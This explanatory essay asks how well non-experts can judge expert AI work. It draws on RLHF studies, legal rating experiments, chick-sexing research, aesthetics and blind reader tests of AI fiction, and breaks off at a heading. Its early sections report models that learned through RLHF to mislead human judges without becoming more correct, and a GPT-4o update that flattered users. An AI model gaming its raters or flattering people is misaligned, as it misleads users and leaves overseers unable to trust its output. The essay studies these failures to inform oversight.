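# How well non-experts can judge the work of expert AI systems

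## What a non-expert overseer has to judge

People who use or supervise AI systems often have to judge work they could not have done themselves. Suppose the owner of a small company is about to issue a warrant, a contract that gives an investor the right to buy shares later at a fixed price. The draft has an indemnification clause, which settles who bears the cost if certain things go wrong. The owner has never studied law. She asks an AI system to rewrite the clause in her favour, and within a minute she has a paragraph of fluent legal English that she can sign, send back or pay a lawyer to read. This is ordinary commercial work, and *JudgmentBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) included revising such a clause among 30 legal tasks on which practising lawyers assessed an AI system's output.

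The owner is a non-expert overseer, a person who must accept, reject or rate an AI system's output in a field where they lack specialist training. Whether someone is a non-expert depends on the task, so a lawyer who could quickly settle the owner's question would be a non-expert when judging a brain scan. In a post on the forum LessWrong, Ansh divided the work people want from AI systems into tasks they can do themselves, tasks they cannot do but whose results they can evaluate, and tasks they can neither do nor accurately evaluate. The owner cannot write the clause, but it is less clear whether she can evaluate it, and she may well misjudge her own ability to do so.

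### Ratings in training, approval in use

If the overseer is rating answers for a developer, her verdict becomes training data. Most developers use some form of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) describe in three steps in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. The developer first collects human evaluations of a model's outputs, often by showing people two answers and asking which is better. It then trains a second model, the reward model, to predict those evaluations. Finally, it adjusts the original model to produce outputs that the reward model scores highly. Some developers have people or models score answers against a rubric, a list of criteria with points attached, and base the reward on those scores.

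A mistaken rating therefore affects more than the answer it was given to. If raters tend to prefer confident answers, the reward model learns that preference, and training pushes the AI system towards confidence in conversations that no rater will read. Errors that many raters share are more dangerous than scattered ones. Ansh notes that training on a weaker person's labels may still work if that person labels only the cases they are sure of, or if the real pattern in the data is easier to learn than their biases.

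Wen and colleagues tested this on two models with 7 billion parameters, one answering questions about long passages and the other writing programs. They recruited 35 experienced readers and 10 students of computer science or electronic engineering, who judged outputs from before and after RLHF without knowing which was which. After RLHF, approval rose by 6.0 or 9.4 percentage points on the reading questions, depending on the reward model, and by 14.3 points on the programs, but correctness barely changed. Models trained on correctness itself misled people far less often, which suggests that the flawed reward was the cause. The models tested are much weaker than those of 2026, so the sizes of these effects may not carry over.

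Something similar happened in ChatGPT, which has a very large number of users. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then one of ChatGPT's main models, and added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. The new version flattered people, validated their doubts and urged them to act impulsively. OpenAI began withdrawing it three days after completing the release. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives the early diagnosis that several changes had together weakened the main reward signal, and that user feedback can favour agreeable answers. Users had accurately reported what they liked, but the company needed them to judge something else.

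People also judge AI outputs in deployment, before those outputs take effect. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) defines human oversight as deliberately monitoring a system and intervening to reduce the risks of using it. In its example, an AI tool marks suspected bleeding on a head scan, a radiologist or emergency doctor reviews the marks, and a senior radiologist audits the decisions. A wrong approval means a missed bleed in one patient, and a wrong rejection wastes time or leads to unnecessary treatment. The harm is less widespread than harm from a wrong judgment in training, but it is immediate. According to the paper, catching errors depends on how detectable they are, what the overseer is able to detect, and whether the available interventions work. When these conditions aren't met, the overseer is responsible for harm they cannot prevent.

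Accepting AI output or advice that is wrong is usually called over-reliance. Approval rates alone do not measure it. Users of the programming tool Claude Code approve 97% of its permission requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, a post defending the company's move away from manual review. Most of those requests are probably harmless, as Anthropic acknowledges, so a careful reviewer would approve most of them too.

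In the European Commission's text of the EU's AI Act, *Article 26* requires organisations that deploy high-risk systems to assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority" and to support them. *Article 14* requires that the system enable those people to understand its limits, interpret its output correctly, stay aware that they may rely on it too much, and override it. Neither article sets a test for whether an overseer can tell a sound output from a flawed one. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, which amended the Act in July 2026, applies these duties from 2 December 2027 to the high-risk uses listed in Annex III, and from 2 August 2028 to systems that count as high-risk under the product legislation in Annex I. It also changed a separate duty on AI literacy, so that organisations must support their staff's learning but need not guarantee that anyone reaches a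 particular level.

### Two accounts of recognition

On one account, such competence consists of little more than attention. Anyone who looks carefully can recognize quality, much as a diner who cannot cook can tell that the soup is too salty. We can call this direct recognition, which means judging quality from what one perceives or experiences, without specialist categories. People who hold that evaluating a thing is easier than producing it often have this in mind. If this account is right, the company owner needs time and a reason to care, and her lack of legal training matters less than it seems.

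The rival account holds that recognition depends on acquired categories, which are distinctions learned through instruction or practice that let a person notice or classify features others overlook. A lawyer reading the indemnification clause may look for a cap on the amount payable and check whether the obligation outlives the contract, and so would notice if the cap were missing. The owner misses the omission because she was not expecting a cap. On this account, judging the clause requires category-dependent recognition, which is possible only with the relevant acquired categories, so rereading it will not help her.

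Research on colour gives some evidence for the second account. Jules Davidoff reported in 2001 that English speakers tell two shades apart more easily when one is blue and the other green, but not when the shades fall on either side of the border between *nol* and *wor*, two colour words in the Berinmo language. Berinmo speakers show the reverse pattern. Learned categories thus seem to make some differences easier to see but not others. Colour research also shows that people can still see differences within a single category, although these look smaller, so someone who lacks a category may still notice a difference. It is uncertain how far either finding applies to contracts, because a clause without a cap does not look even slightly unusual on the page.

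A middle position is that non-experts can judge some properties of an output but not others. *Counting on Consensus* (2026), a paper on measuring agreement between people who label text, offers some support for this. Pooled labels from non-experts can be highly reliable for general tasks, such as deciding whether a passage is positive or negative in tone. Legal text often needs specialists, who can apply its concepts consistently and resolve ambiguities that others misread. In the warrant example, the owner can check that the clause names the right company and that its sentences make sense, but she can't check whether it protects her.

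Few people would dispute the middle position in general terms, but stated so generally it is not much use to an overseer, who needs to know which properties they can judge in a particular field. That may not depend on how hard the work is. Ansh suggests that designing secure cryptographic protocols could be as difficult as making advanced AI safe, and that people have made more progress on the protocols partly because they have worked on them more. If so, what anyone can evaluate depends partly on the distinctions and tests that a field has developed so far.

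Non-experts can also be misled when they can judge some properties of a piece of work but not others. Fluency, length and warmth are surface cues, which anyone can notice but which may not go with quality. An owner who sees that the clause is well written may infer that it is also legally sound. That inference was perhaps reasonable with human lawyers, because people who write polished clauses have usually been taught what goes into them, but an AI system can write a polished clause whether or not it is sound.

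### Ranking, detecting, naming, and knowing that one cannot tell

"Can she judge it?" covers at least four different tasks, and a person may manage one and fail at another.

Ranking two outputs is easier than scoring one output alone, as the psychologist Louis Thurstone argued in 1927, and Yang and colleagues found a large difference between the two methods among lawyers. A lawyer with more than 30 years' experience first confirmed that the differences between three intended levels of quality resembled those in the work of junior lawyers. The model Claude Opus 4.6 then wrote answers at each level for every task, and practising lawyers either compared the answers in pairs or scored them against an expert-written rubric. The rank correlation between the lawyers' order and the intended order averaged 0.908 for comparisons and 0.150 for rubric scores, where 1 is an exact match and 0 is no relation.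 The comparisons also took less than half as long as the scoring.

Those averages overstate how reliable individual judgements were. Individual comparisons matched the intended order only about 67% of the time, against 54% for rubric scores, and the high correlation appears once many judgements are pooled. Part of the gap between the two methods may also come from these particular rubrics, which could have missed whatever separated the three levels. The judges were also lawyers, so the result does not show that the company owner could rank two clauses, and even if she could, the better one may still be one she should not sign.

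To detect a flaw, the overseer has to decide whether anything is wrong with a single output, without another to compare it to. Naming the flaw is a further step. Before the GPT-4o release, some of OpenAI's expert testers indicated that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, and others worried about its tone, but none of the hands-on testing explicitly flagged sycophancy. OpenAI had favourable numbers from its user trials and launched anyway, a decision it later called wrong. Naming a flaw matters even after someone has detected it, because a vague unease is easily outweighed by favourable data and gives little idea of what to fix.

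Finally, an overseer has to recognize when they cannot tell whether the work is correct. This may be the most useful ability for the owner, because it would lead her to consult a lawyer. In the study by Wen and colleagues, readers and programmers rated their confidence that each output was correct as 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100%. After the model was trained with RLHF, the readers marked more wrong answers as correct with complete confidence. The programmers' errors clustered at 75%, perhaps because they knew the problems were hard and did not expect any program to be free of bugs. The payment scheme discouraged people from choosing 50%, so these figures are weak evidence of how confident the judges really were. They do suggest that answers can become more misleading without making judges less confident.

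### Scoring a judge

To score a non-expert, a researcher needs a reference judgement, which is the expert verdict or known answer that counts as correct. The researcher can then measure the judge's sensitivity, which is the share of flawed outputs the judge flags, and specificity, which is the share of sound outputs the judge passes. For example, a judge who flags 8 of 10 flawed outputs and passes 81 of 90 sound ones has a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 90%.

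Neither sensitivity nor specificity means much without the other. An overseer who approves every output without reading it has perfect specificity but zero sensitivity. If 10 of 100 outputs are flawed, that overseer is still right 90% of the time, so overall accuracy doesn't show that they missed every flaw.

Wen and colleagues report what they call the false positive rate, the share of wrong outputs that people accepted as correct. Subtracting it from 100% gives sensitivity in the sense used here:

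| Task and reward model | Sensitivity before RLHF | Sensitivity after RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Reading questions, reward model trained for the task | 59.0% | 34.9% |
| Reading questions, general reward model | 53.3% | 29.8% |
| Programs | 70.4% | 52.1% |

These judges were competent, but they had only three minutes for a reading question and ten for a program. More time might have helped them. But the programmers spent slightly longer on the outputs produced after RLHF and still caught fewer of the errors, so lack of effort does not explain the fall.

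An overseer who cannot judge an output by inspection may be able to use an outcome check, a test of what the output does or leads to. Baking the cake is an outcome check on a recipe. The programmers could run each program on test cases of their own, though the value of this check depended on the cases they chose. One program passed every test that the human judges wrote but only 26.8% of the fuller set that came with the problem. Outcome checks are less useful in law. Yang and colleagues reject case outcomes as a measure of a brief's quality, because a strong brief can lose when the facts are bad and a weak one can win when the law is clear.

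Reference judgements also differ in strength. Three to five people without a time limit settled the correct answers to the reading questions, and an average of 34 tests determined whether a program was correct. The legal tasks had no independent answer, so the researchers built in the quality differences beforehand. *Counting on Consensus* cautions that specialists on a reference panel may agree closely because they have similar backgrounds and share a bias. A non-expert who disagrees with such a panel has probably missed something, but the score alone cannot rule out a mistake by the panel.

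## Sexing day-old chicks: how quickly a missing category can be taught

The reference judgement of a day-old chick's sex is unusually secure, because anyone who doubts it can cut the chick open and look at its sex organs. Egg producers want to know the sex early because males lay no eggs, eat feed and get in the way of the females. But the comb and other outward signs appear only about a month after hatching, and people farmed chickens for centuries before a visible difference between the sexes at birth was discovered in Japan in the late 1920s. In 1934 a Japanese delegation demonstrated the method to hatcheries from Washington state, and schools for professional chick sexers opened in Washington and California the same year.

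Chick sexing had a reputation for taking years to learn, and in *Sexing Day-Old Chicks*, Biederman and Shiffrar (1987) set out to discover why. Irving Biederman, a psychologist of perception, had studied a figure with 18 photographs of chick genitals on and off for almost two decades without working out what separated the males from the females. Nearly all the other psychologists who had studied the figure had failed too, which suggests that recognition is not mainly a matter of looking carefully.

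### A minute with an instruction sheet

Heimer Carlson had sexed 55 million chicks over 50 years. The researchers watched him work and then asked him to circle the part of each photograph that mattered. He circled the bead, a pinhead-sized bump inside the vent (the opening under the chick's tail). When they compared the circled areas, they saw that the bead bulged outwards in males and was flat or hollow in females. Carlson agreed when they showed him a sketch of the difference.

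They put this on a single sheet, with instructions for finding the bead using two large lobes near the bottom of each picture. They compared the male bead to a ball or a watermelon and the female bead to an upside-down pine tree or something flat, and included drawings of each.

The subjects were 36 students and faculty members at two universities, none of whom reported experience of chick sexing. They first sorted the 18 photographs by intuition, knowing that half were male, and got no feedback. Those at Santa Cruz then spent about a minute with the sheet and sorted the photographs again in a new order, while those at Buffalo sorted them again without the sheet. Five professionals, who had worked full-time for an average of 24 years, judged the same photographs.

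| Group | Correct on the 18 pictures | Expected score if each type appeared as often as in real flocks |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained subjects, first attempt | 60.5% | 65.3% |
| Untrained subjects, after the sheet | 84% | 89.8% |
| Professionals | 72% | 84.1% |

The 16 people who had no sheet fell from 59.0% to 54.1% on their second attempt, so simply trying again did not produce the gain. The two groups came from different universities, so the comparison was not properly randomized, but a difference between campuses is unlikely to explain a 30-point gap on the second attempt.

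The first attempts were better than chance because most people took a prominent bead as a sign that the chick was male. This surface cue failed when a male had a small bead or a female had a large hollow one.

Biederman and Shiffrar put more weight on which pictures people got wrong. They calculated the share of each group that judged each picture correctly, then correlated those shares between groups. The correlation between the untrained subjects and the professionals rose from .21 before instruction to .82 after it, which means that the two groups now tended to miss the same pictures. People who had found some other cue might also have reached 84%, but they would probably have made different mistakes. The .82 may be imprecise, since it rests on 18 pictures and five professionals, and two random halves of the professionals correlated with each other at only .57.

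### Why the professionals scored so low

Professional sexers are more than 98% accurate at work, where they sex about 1,000 chicks an hour, but they scored only 72% on the photographs. One reason is that the photographs came from a poultry scientist, T. H. Canfield, who had chosen them to illustrate rare and difficult types. Canfield had also counted how often each type occurred among 10,000 chicks. Weighting the scores by those counts raises the professionals' score to 84.1%, and they never misjudged the most common types.

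That accounts for about half of the shortfall. The researchers could only guess that the rest arose because still pictures hide information. A sexer holding a doubtful chick can make the bead swell and shrink by varying finger pressure, which probably makes its shape easier to judge. None of the professionals had seen photographs of chick genitals before. In one picture, the camera angle made a female's hollow bead appear to bulge, and all five called the chick male.

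The sheet taught only the visual part of a job that also takes very skilled hands, and the researchers thought it highly unlikely that their trainees could match professionals in a hatchery. The experiment therefore does not show that a minute of reading is worth more than 24 years of practice. Rare cases also matter more in a hatchery than the averages suggest. In the 1960s, one hatchery paid sexers one cent for each correct bird and charged them 35 cents for each mistake. At those rates, someone who was right 89.8% of the time would have lost about $2.67 per hundred birds, and someone right 95% of the time would still have lost 80 cents.

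The professionals estimated that they had reached 95% accuracy after about ten weeks. They took between two and six years to reach their best level, which averaged 99.4%, and several said they spent that time learning all the different types. A short lesson can therefore give a novice most of an expert's accuracy, but not the last few percentage points that employers pay for. An overseer who has to catch rare flaws may also learn most of the task quickly and still lack the accuracy the job requires.

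### What made the short lesson possible

Biederman had enough time and motivation, and he knew that the figure showed both sexes, but he did not know where to look. Each photograph is a jumble of folds and swellings, and a person could compare dozens of them without ever comparing the beads. Carlson used a pen to show him where to look.

The difference was also easier to learn because anybody can see it once they look in the right place. A bulge looks convex from almost any angle. Biederman and Shiffrar argue that people pick up this kind of contrast readily but are slow and inaccurate at judging lengths or degrees of curvature. Their other example is a set of seven tanks, four from NATO countries and three from the Warsaw Pact. Most people have seen tanks on television but could not sort these. They can do so once told that the Warsaw Pact tanks are the ones whose turrets are completely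 rounded at the back, without notches. A rule that combined features, such as six wheels on the ground and a curved hatch cover, would be far harder to learn. Some categories may have no simple contrast, and then the learner has to weigh many cues or match each case to remembered examples.

Finally, sexers could find out who was right. When a chick puzzled one of them, colleagues examined it too, and if they disagreed they cut it open on the spot. Hatcheries also kept careful records of accuracy, because pay depended on them. Without these checks, Carlson's circles would have shown only what a respected expert believed, and a mistaken belief shared across the trade could have survived for decades. But some sexers called doubtful birds male, which hid any mistake, presumably because nobody kept the males long enough to find out.

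### What experts can say about their own skill

The researchers worded the rule on the sheet themselves. Some sexers did describe males as "round" and females as "pointy", but none remembered seeing a simple diagram during training. They had learned by sexing live birds, and experts then checked their answers. They said they looked for the bead and also matched each chick to a "type". One reported 45 types for each sex, and another had heard there were more than a thousand.

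Other accounts of the trade make the skill sound more mysterious. Horsey, in *The art of chicken sexing* (2002), cites a sexer whose colleague said of one chick, "There was nothing there but I knew it was a cockerel". Such remarks interest philosophers because they seem to describe knowledge without a reason to support it. Horsey thinks the sexers are using particular features but cannot observe themselves doing so. His evidence comes from experiments on reading. Practised readers feel they take in whole words at a glance, yet when experimenters asked whether a word named a flower and then showed "rows", which sounds like "rose", people often said yes. They must have been turning letters into sounds without noticing.

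Horsey argues this by analogy and offers no direct test on sexers. The 1987 experiment gives the argument some support, since a rule about one feature reproduced much of the professionals' pattern of mistakes. The rare types fit the argument less well, because the sexers may have judged them by features that no one has yet described.

Experts may therefore have the category a novice needs and still be unable to teach it. In 1940 Britain urgently needed people who could identify aircraft, and a few enthusiasts were very good at it. They did not know how they had learned, so the training centres had to develop their methods partly by trial and error. Specialists who try to write down their standards for judging AI answers may have the same difficulty. Carlson's case suggests it can help to ask experts to point out what matters in particular examples and let someone else look for the rule.

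An expert's immediate impression can also be wrong. Birdwatchers use the word "jizz" for the overall look that lets them recognize a bird when it is too far away to make out its separate features, and they generally want such identifications confirmed. Horsey describes a crowd that gathered to see a distant wader whose jizz nobody recognized. When it came closer, it turned out to be a very common species that had lost its tail.

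### Seeing more, or remembering more

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Perceptual Learning* (2017) defines perceptual learning as a long-lasting change in perception that results from practice or experience. Psychologists have long disagreed about what changes. James and Eleanor Gibson set out two possibilities in *Perceptual learning: differentiation or enrichment?* (1955). *The History and Philosophy of Ecological Psychology* explains that on an enrichment theory, the senses deliver poor and ambiguous information, and people learn to fill it out by inference from what they already know. On a differentiation theory, which the Gibsons favoured, the information is there from the start and people learn to pick it out. Leo Postman replied the same year, defending the view that people learn by association, coming to connect different responses with things they used to treat alike.

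The dispute affects what an overseer needs in practice. If learning is mostly differentiation, the overseer may only need someone to point out what is already on the page. If it depends mostly on memory, the overseer needs a stock of past cases, which nobody can supply in a minute.

The chick experiment partly supports both sides. The shape of the bead was in the photographs for all the years that Biederman failed to use it, which favours the Gibsons. But the sheet also told subjects that round means male, which they could not have learned just by looking. Some may have already seen the round beads without knowing what they meant. The professionals also talk of matching types, which sounds like memory. Because the second test came straight after the lesson, it is unclear whether the subjects had begun to see the chicks differently or were just following a rule.

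Tanaka, Curran and Sheinberg (2005), in *The Training and Transfer of Real-World Perceptual Expertise*, separated the effect of looking at birds from the effect of categorizing them by species. Over a week, students saw pictures of ten species of owl and ten species of wading bird, with the same number of training trials for each family. Half the students learned the names of the owl species but called every heron and egret a "wading bird". The other half learned the names of the wading bird species but called every owl an "owl". Before and after training, all the students saw pairs of pictures, each for 150 milliseconds, and judged whether the two birds belonged to the same species. The researchers scored these judgments with d′, which is zero when a person cannot tell same from different and higher when discrimination is better.

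The students' average score on the training pictures rose from 1.87 to 4.13 for birds they had learned by species, and from 1.66 to 2.21 for birds they had seen just as often but learned only by family. Training by species also helped with new photographs of the same species, though the advantage was smaller, with scores of 2.81 against 1.85 for owls and 2.37 against 1.85 for wading birds. With species the students had never seen, it still helped for wading birds, but the difference for owls was too small to be reliable. These results describe fairly quick learners, because the researchers started with 28 students and dropped the seven who could not learn six species on the first day.

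Exposure alone therefore helped only a little, and related experiments found even less benefit. *A reevaluation of the electrophysiological correlates of expert object processing* (Scott, Tanaka and colleagues, 2006) used the same two families of birds and found that only training by species improved discrimination. In *Birds of a Feather Flock Together* (2008), people who learned bird categories with correct feedback became proficient, while accuracy after visual exposure alone stayed between 55% and 65%. Exposure may help more with other kinds of material. According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, perceptual learning can take place without feedback or even conscious attention.

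These results don't decide between the Gibsons and Postman. Having to name the species made students attend to differences that were in every picture, as the Gibsons would expect. But the students did much better on pictures they had trained with than on new ones, which suggests that they partly remembered individual pictures. Psychologists are still testing associative explanations against their rivals. *Perceptual learning mechanisms with single-stimulus exposure* (Sanjuán and Nelson, 2026) did so with an online video game. For an overseer, the more useful finding is that experience helps most when it forces a person to draw the relevant distinctions. A company owner who has signed dozens of contracts, but thought of each one only as "a contract", is much like the students who called every owl an owl.

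### Quality is not like sex

A lawyer could probably take about a minute to teach that owner to look for a missing cap on an indemnity, by showing her where the cap normally appears. Anyone can see whether a figure is there. But while the shape of the bead is usually enough to determine a chick's sex, which is all the hatchery needs to know, the presence of a cap is not enough to determine whether the clause is a good one. That depends on how high the cap is, what the company could afford to pay and what the owner gave up to get it. Competent lawyers might disagree about the answer, and they have no test to settle it as dissection can settle the sex of a chick.

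A chick is either male or female, whereas quality usually comes in degrees and along several dimensions, and people can disagree about how much each dimension should count. Training may still help them notice more. *How we learn to like* (2025), a review of how people develop tastes, connects perceptual learning with appreciation and describes how experience reveals characteristics that people could not notice before. But noticing a characteristic is different from valuing it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a contrarian who changes his opinion of a favourite beer when he finds that everyone else has come to like it, though it may taste exactly as it did before. Two people could likewise learn to detect the same slight bitterness in a beer and still disagree about whether it makes the beer better.

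## Painting and fiction: whether quality depends on the category a work is judged in

In *Of the Standard of Taste* (1757), the Scottish philosopher David Hume explains disagreements about art with a story from *Don Quixote* in which two people notice different things in the same wine. Two of Sancho Panza's kinsmen give their opinion of a large cask of wine that is supposed to be excellent. One says the wine is good apart from a slight taste of leather, and the other says it is good apart from a taste of iron. Everyone laughs at them until somebody empties the cask and finds an old key on a leather thong at the bottom.

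### The key at the bottom of the cask

Hume held that beauty is a feeling in the person, not a quality of the object. But he thought certain qualities of objects naturally produce the feeling, and that people differ in how well they detect these qualities when they are faint or mixed together. He called this ability delicacy of taste. The kinsmen would have had this delicacy even if nobody had emptied the cask, but convincing the people laughing at them would have been much harder.

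Hume expected general principles of art to confirm a critic's judgment, as the key confirmed the wine tasters' judgment. The critic first gets a doubter to accept a principle by showing him examples in which he feels its effect. The critic then shows that the same principle applies to a passage in which the doubter felt nothing, and the doubter has to conclude that he missed something.

The key is weaker evidence than this argument needs. It confirms that the wine contained iron and leather and that the two men could taste them, but not that the wine was otherwise good or that a hint of leather makes wine worse. Each kinsman also missed what the other found, so either report alone would have been incomplete.

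Hume thought that practice improves delicacy of taste. A beginner's impression of any kind of art is confused, and he can at most call the whole work beautiful or ugly. With experience he comes to see the merits and faults of each part. Hume also wanted critics to go over an important work more than once, because a first reading is hurried and some showy writing pleases at first but soon becomes tiresome.

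Hume thinks a good judge needs three qualities besides delicacy and practice. He must have compared many works, since someone who knows only crude ballads has no reason to find them crude. He must put aside prejudice, which includes viewing a work from the position of its intended audience. And he needs good sense to judge how well the parts of a work serve its purpose. For Hume, the standard of taste is the joint verdict of critics who have all five qualities.

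Hume himself asked how anyone could find such critics or tell them from pretenders, and he called the question embarrassing. Picking out a good judge seems to require good judgement. To check that a critic has compared the best works, for instance, one must already know which works are best. Hume replied that whether a person has good sense and a delicate imagination is a question of fact, which people can argue about like any other. He added that such people stand out in society and that good writing keeps its admirers. Homer pleased readers in Athens and Rome, and still pleased them in Paris and London two thousand years later.

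Non-experts can check some marks of a good judge more easily than others. Someone who knows nothing about wine could test a taster's delicacy by hiding a key in a cask and seeing whether the taster notices. Nobody has an equally simple test for good sense or freedom from prejudice. Lasting admiration is good evidence of Homer's quality, but it can't help anyone judge a story that an AI system has just written.

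Readers of Hume's essay have never agreed on what his standard is. Friday (1998), in *Hume's Sceptical Standard of Taste*, finds hints of at least four: a set of rules, a decision by critics, the response of an ideal spectator and the test of time. These could lead to different verdicts on the same work. Hume also allowed that two good judges may differ without either being at fault. A reader may prefer Ovid at twenty, Horace at forty and Tacitus at fifty, and Hume thought no standard could settle which of these preferences is right.

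### Seeing that something is graceful

The British philosopher Frank Sibley doubted that any principle could prove an aesthetic judgement correct. In "Aesthetic Concepts" (1959) he separated features that anyone with normal eyesight and intelligence can notice, such as a curved line or a pale colour, from aesthetic qualities such as grace, delicacy and garishness. The aesthetic qualities depend on the ordinary features, so a critic might say that a vase is delicate because of its slender curves and pale glaze. But no list of ordinary features guarantees delicacy, and another vase that fits the same description may look insipid. At most, a list can rule out an aesthetic quality, since a picture painted entirely in pale pastels could hardly be garish.

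On this view, a person has to look and cannot infer the answer. 銭 (Sen), in *Categorizing Art*, similarly describes the traditional assumption that people see that a thing is graceful rather than work it out by thinking. Sibley thought that not everybody can see such qualities, because doing so takes taste, which some people have more of than others and which critics help to develop. A critic points to a line, offers a comparison or a metaphor, and repeats herself until the listener sees the quality too. Hume had similarly observed that many people who barely notice beauty on their own can enjoy a fine stroke once somebody points it out.

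Sibley's account makes it harder to separate direct recognition from recognition that depends on learned categories. A trained viewer may see at once that a vase is delicate, without any sense of applying her training, so the fact that a judgement is immediate is poor evidence that anyone could have made it. His account also implies a limit on rubrics, because if no list of features is sufficient for good prose, an AI system could satisfy every item on a rubric and still write something dull. However, Sibley argued from how people use aesthetic words and did not test whether trained viewers agree about which vases are delicate.

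### A society that makes guernicas

In *Categories of Art* (1970), the American philosopher Kendall Walton agreed that people perceive aesthetic qualities, but argued that the qualities they perceive depend on the category in which they perceive the work. He was arguing against formalism, then the dominant view, which held that critics should consider only what they can see or hear in the work itself.

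He sorted a work's features into three kinds, always relative to a category. A standard feature helps make the work a member of the category, as flatness does for paintings. A variable feature, such as the particular colours and shapes in a painting, makes no difference to membership. A contra-standard feature tends to exclude the work, as a solid object sticking out of the canvas would. Viewers mostly take standard features for granted. Nobody thinks a marble bust portrays a colourless man cut off at the chest, because whiteness and a missing body are normal for busts. The features that strike people as expressive are usually ones that could have been different in a work of that kind.

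Walton then imagined a society that has no painting but makes works called "guernicas". Every guernica has the colours and shapes of Picasso's *Guernica*, but its surface is in relief, like a map of hilly country. Some are rolling and others are jagged. If Picasso's canvas turned up in this society, people would see it as a perfectly flat guernica.

| | Seen as a painting | Seen as a guernica |
|---|---|---|
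| Flat surface | Standard | Variable |
| Colours and shapes | Variable | Standard |
| Likely impression | Violent, dynamic, disturbing | Cold and lifeless, or restful, or dull |

In the passage quoted in Futility Closet's *Modes of Expression* (2020), Walton supposes that these people would find the flatness of the canvas most striking and would hardly notice the shapes that disturb everyone else.

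The people who laughed at Sancho's kinsmen had failed to taste something. The guernica-makers' mistake, if it is one, is different. They may see every line and colour on the canvas, and could perhaps describe it more accurately than most museum visitors, so looking again would not change their minds.

Walton thought they would be mistaken, because some categories are correct for a work and others are not. He gave four considerations that count towards a category being correct:

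- The work has relatively many of the category's standard features, and few that are contra-standard.
- The work is better, or more interesting, when people perceive it in that category.
- The artist intended or expected people to perceive it in that category.
- The society in which the artist made it already recognized the category.

Picasso's canvas fits both categories on the first point, but he meant it as a painting and lived in a society that made paintings.

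Under the second consideration, people choose the category by judging the work's quality, although they were supposed to use the category to judge quality. The last two considerations work badly for innovators. Aesthetics Today's *Are there correct categories for perception of art?* (2014) uses Picasso's *Les Demoiselles d'Avignon* to argue against similar tests proposed by the philosopher Noël Carroll. Picasso painted it in 1907, before cubism was a recognized category that he could have had in mind.

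Savcic applies Walton's requirements to images from the AI system AICAN and argues that the images lack external properties needed to categorize them correctly. Outputs that someone has requested may be easier to categorize. A person who asks for a limerick has a category in mind and can reasonably judge the output by it, whether or not the system had any intention.

Telling a judge the correct category may not be enough. Walton thought that people learn to perceive works in a category mainly by encountering many examples, so someone who has just learned that a piece is twelve-tone music may still hear only noise. In *Aesthetic Properties*, a later reply to critics, Walton allows that perceiving a work in a category may take perceptual learning and can go wrong. The examples include forgeries and computer-generated music in the style of Brahms. Cavedon-Taylor, introducing a 2020 symposium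 on Walton's original article, describes how the philosopher Stacie Friend extends the idea to literature. A reader who takes a text to be political satire may immediately find it biting, without having to infer this from the genre.

If Walton is right, an untrained judge can see everything in a work, feel sure of the verdict and still be wrong. But Walton invented both the guernica-makers and their reaction. Knowing the correct category tells a judge which features to weigh, but two people who both see *Guernica* as a painting can still disagree about how good it is. Most adults have also read some fiction, so it is unclear whether an ordinary reader of a literary novel is at all like someone who has never seen a painting.

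### Human and AI passages, read blind

Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025), in *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, compared trained and untrained readers directly. They recruited 28 writers from leading American Master of Fine Arts (MFA) programmes in creative writing to write passages of up to 450 words in the style of 50 celebrated authors. For each author, the writers received 20 sample excerpts, a description of the style and an outline of the passage's content. Three AI models, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, got the same instructions. The researchers then fine-tuned GPT-4o (trained it further) on the complete works of each of 30 living authors, except for the excerpt that the passage was meant to imitate.

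The 28 writers also served as the trained readers, though none judged their own work. Another 516 people with college degrees served as general readers. Readers compared unlabelled pairs of passages, one written by a human and one by an AI. To judge quality, they chose the better-written passage. To judge style, they also saw the author's original and chose the passage closer to it. They made 10,920 judgements in total.

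| Comparison with human passages | Trained readers: odds ratio (share choosing AI) | General readers: odds ratio (share choosing AI) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompted AI, style | 0.16 (about 29%) | 1.06 (about 51%) |
| Prompted AI, quality | 0.13 (about 27%) | 1.82 (about 57%) |
| Fine-tuned AI, style | 8.16 (74%) | 16.65 (80%) |
| Fine-tuned AI, quality | 1.87 (58%) | 5.42 (70%) |

An odds ratio above 1 favours the AI, but these ratios can make readers' preferences look stronger than they were. Each ratio divides the odds of choosing the AI passage by the odds of choosing the human one. Because readers had to choose one or the other, this equals the square of the ordinary odds. If readers choose the AI passage in 74% of comparisons, the ordinary odds are about 2.85 to 1 and the ratio is roughly 8.1. The researchers report these percentages for the fine-tuned model, and those for the prompted models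 can be calculated from their ratios. A ratio of 0.13 means that trained readers still chose the AI passage in about one of every four comparisons.

On quality, the general readers leaned towards prompted AI over human writers, while the trained readers strongly preferred the human writers, so the general readers were not simply worse at reaching the same verdict. On style, the general readers showed no preference between the two. Fine-tuning the AI then moved both groups towards it.

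*Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (Chakrabarty and Dhillon, January 2026), a companion paper, compares the same 28 writers with a smaller lay group of 131 and counts each group's majority verdict on each pair. When the AI was prompted, a majority of the writers judged the human passage better written in 82.7% of pairs, compared with 44.0% for a majority of the lay judges. After fine-tuning, the gap shrank from 38.7 percentage points to 6.7. The gap on style went from 19.3 points to about one point in the opposite direction.

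Chakrabarty and Dhillon found no statistically significant difference between the groups after fine-tuning, but they had only 90 pairs in that condition. Chakrabarty and colleagues, with many more general readers, did find a significant difference. General readers favoured the fine-tuned model by a wider margin, especially on quality. Fine-tuning therefore greatly reduced the gap between the groups but did not eliminate it.

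Some of the change may have come from other differences between the two conditions. The fine-tuned comparisons covered 30 authors instead of 50 and used only GPT-4o. That model had done particularly badly with trained readers when prompted, winning 12% of the majority verdicts on quality. It won about five times as many after fine-tuning. The researchers also had GPT-4o correct grammar, awkward constructions and logical slips in the fine-tuned passages, a step they do not mention for the prompted ones. All three models are old by 2026 standards, so the trained readers' dislike of prompted AI may not extend to current systems.

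### The reasons readers gave

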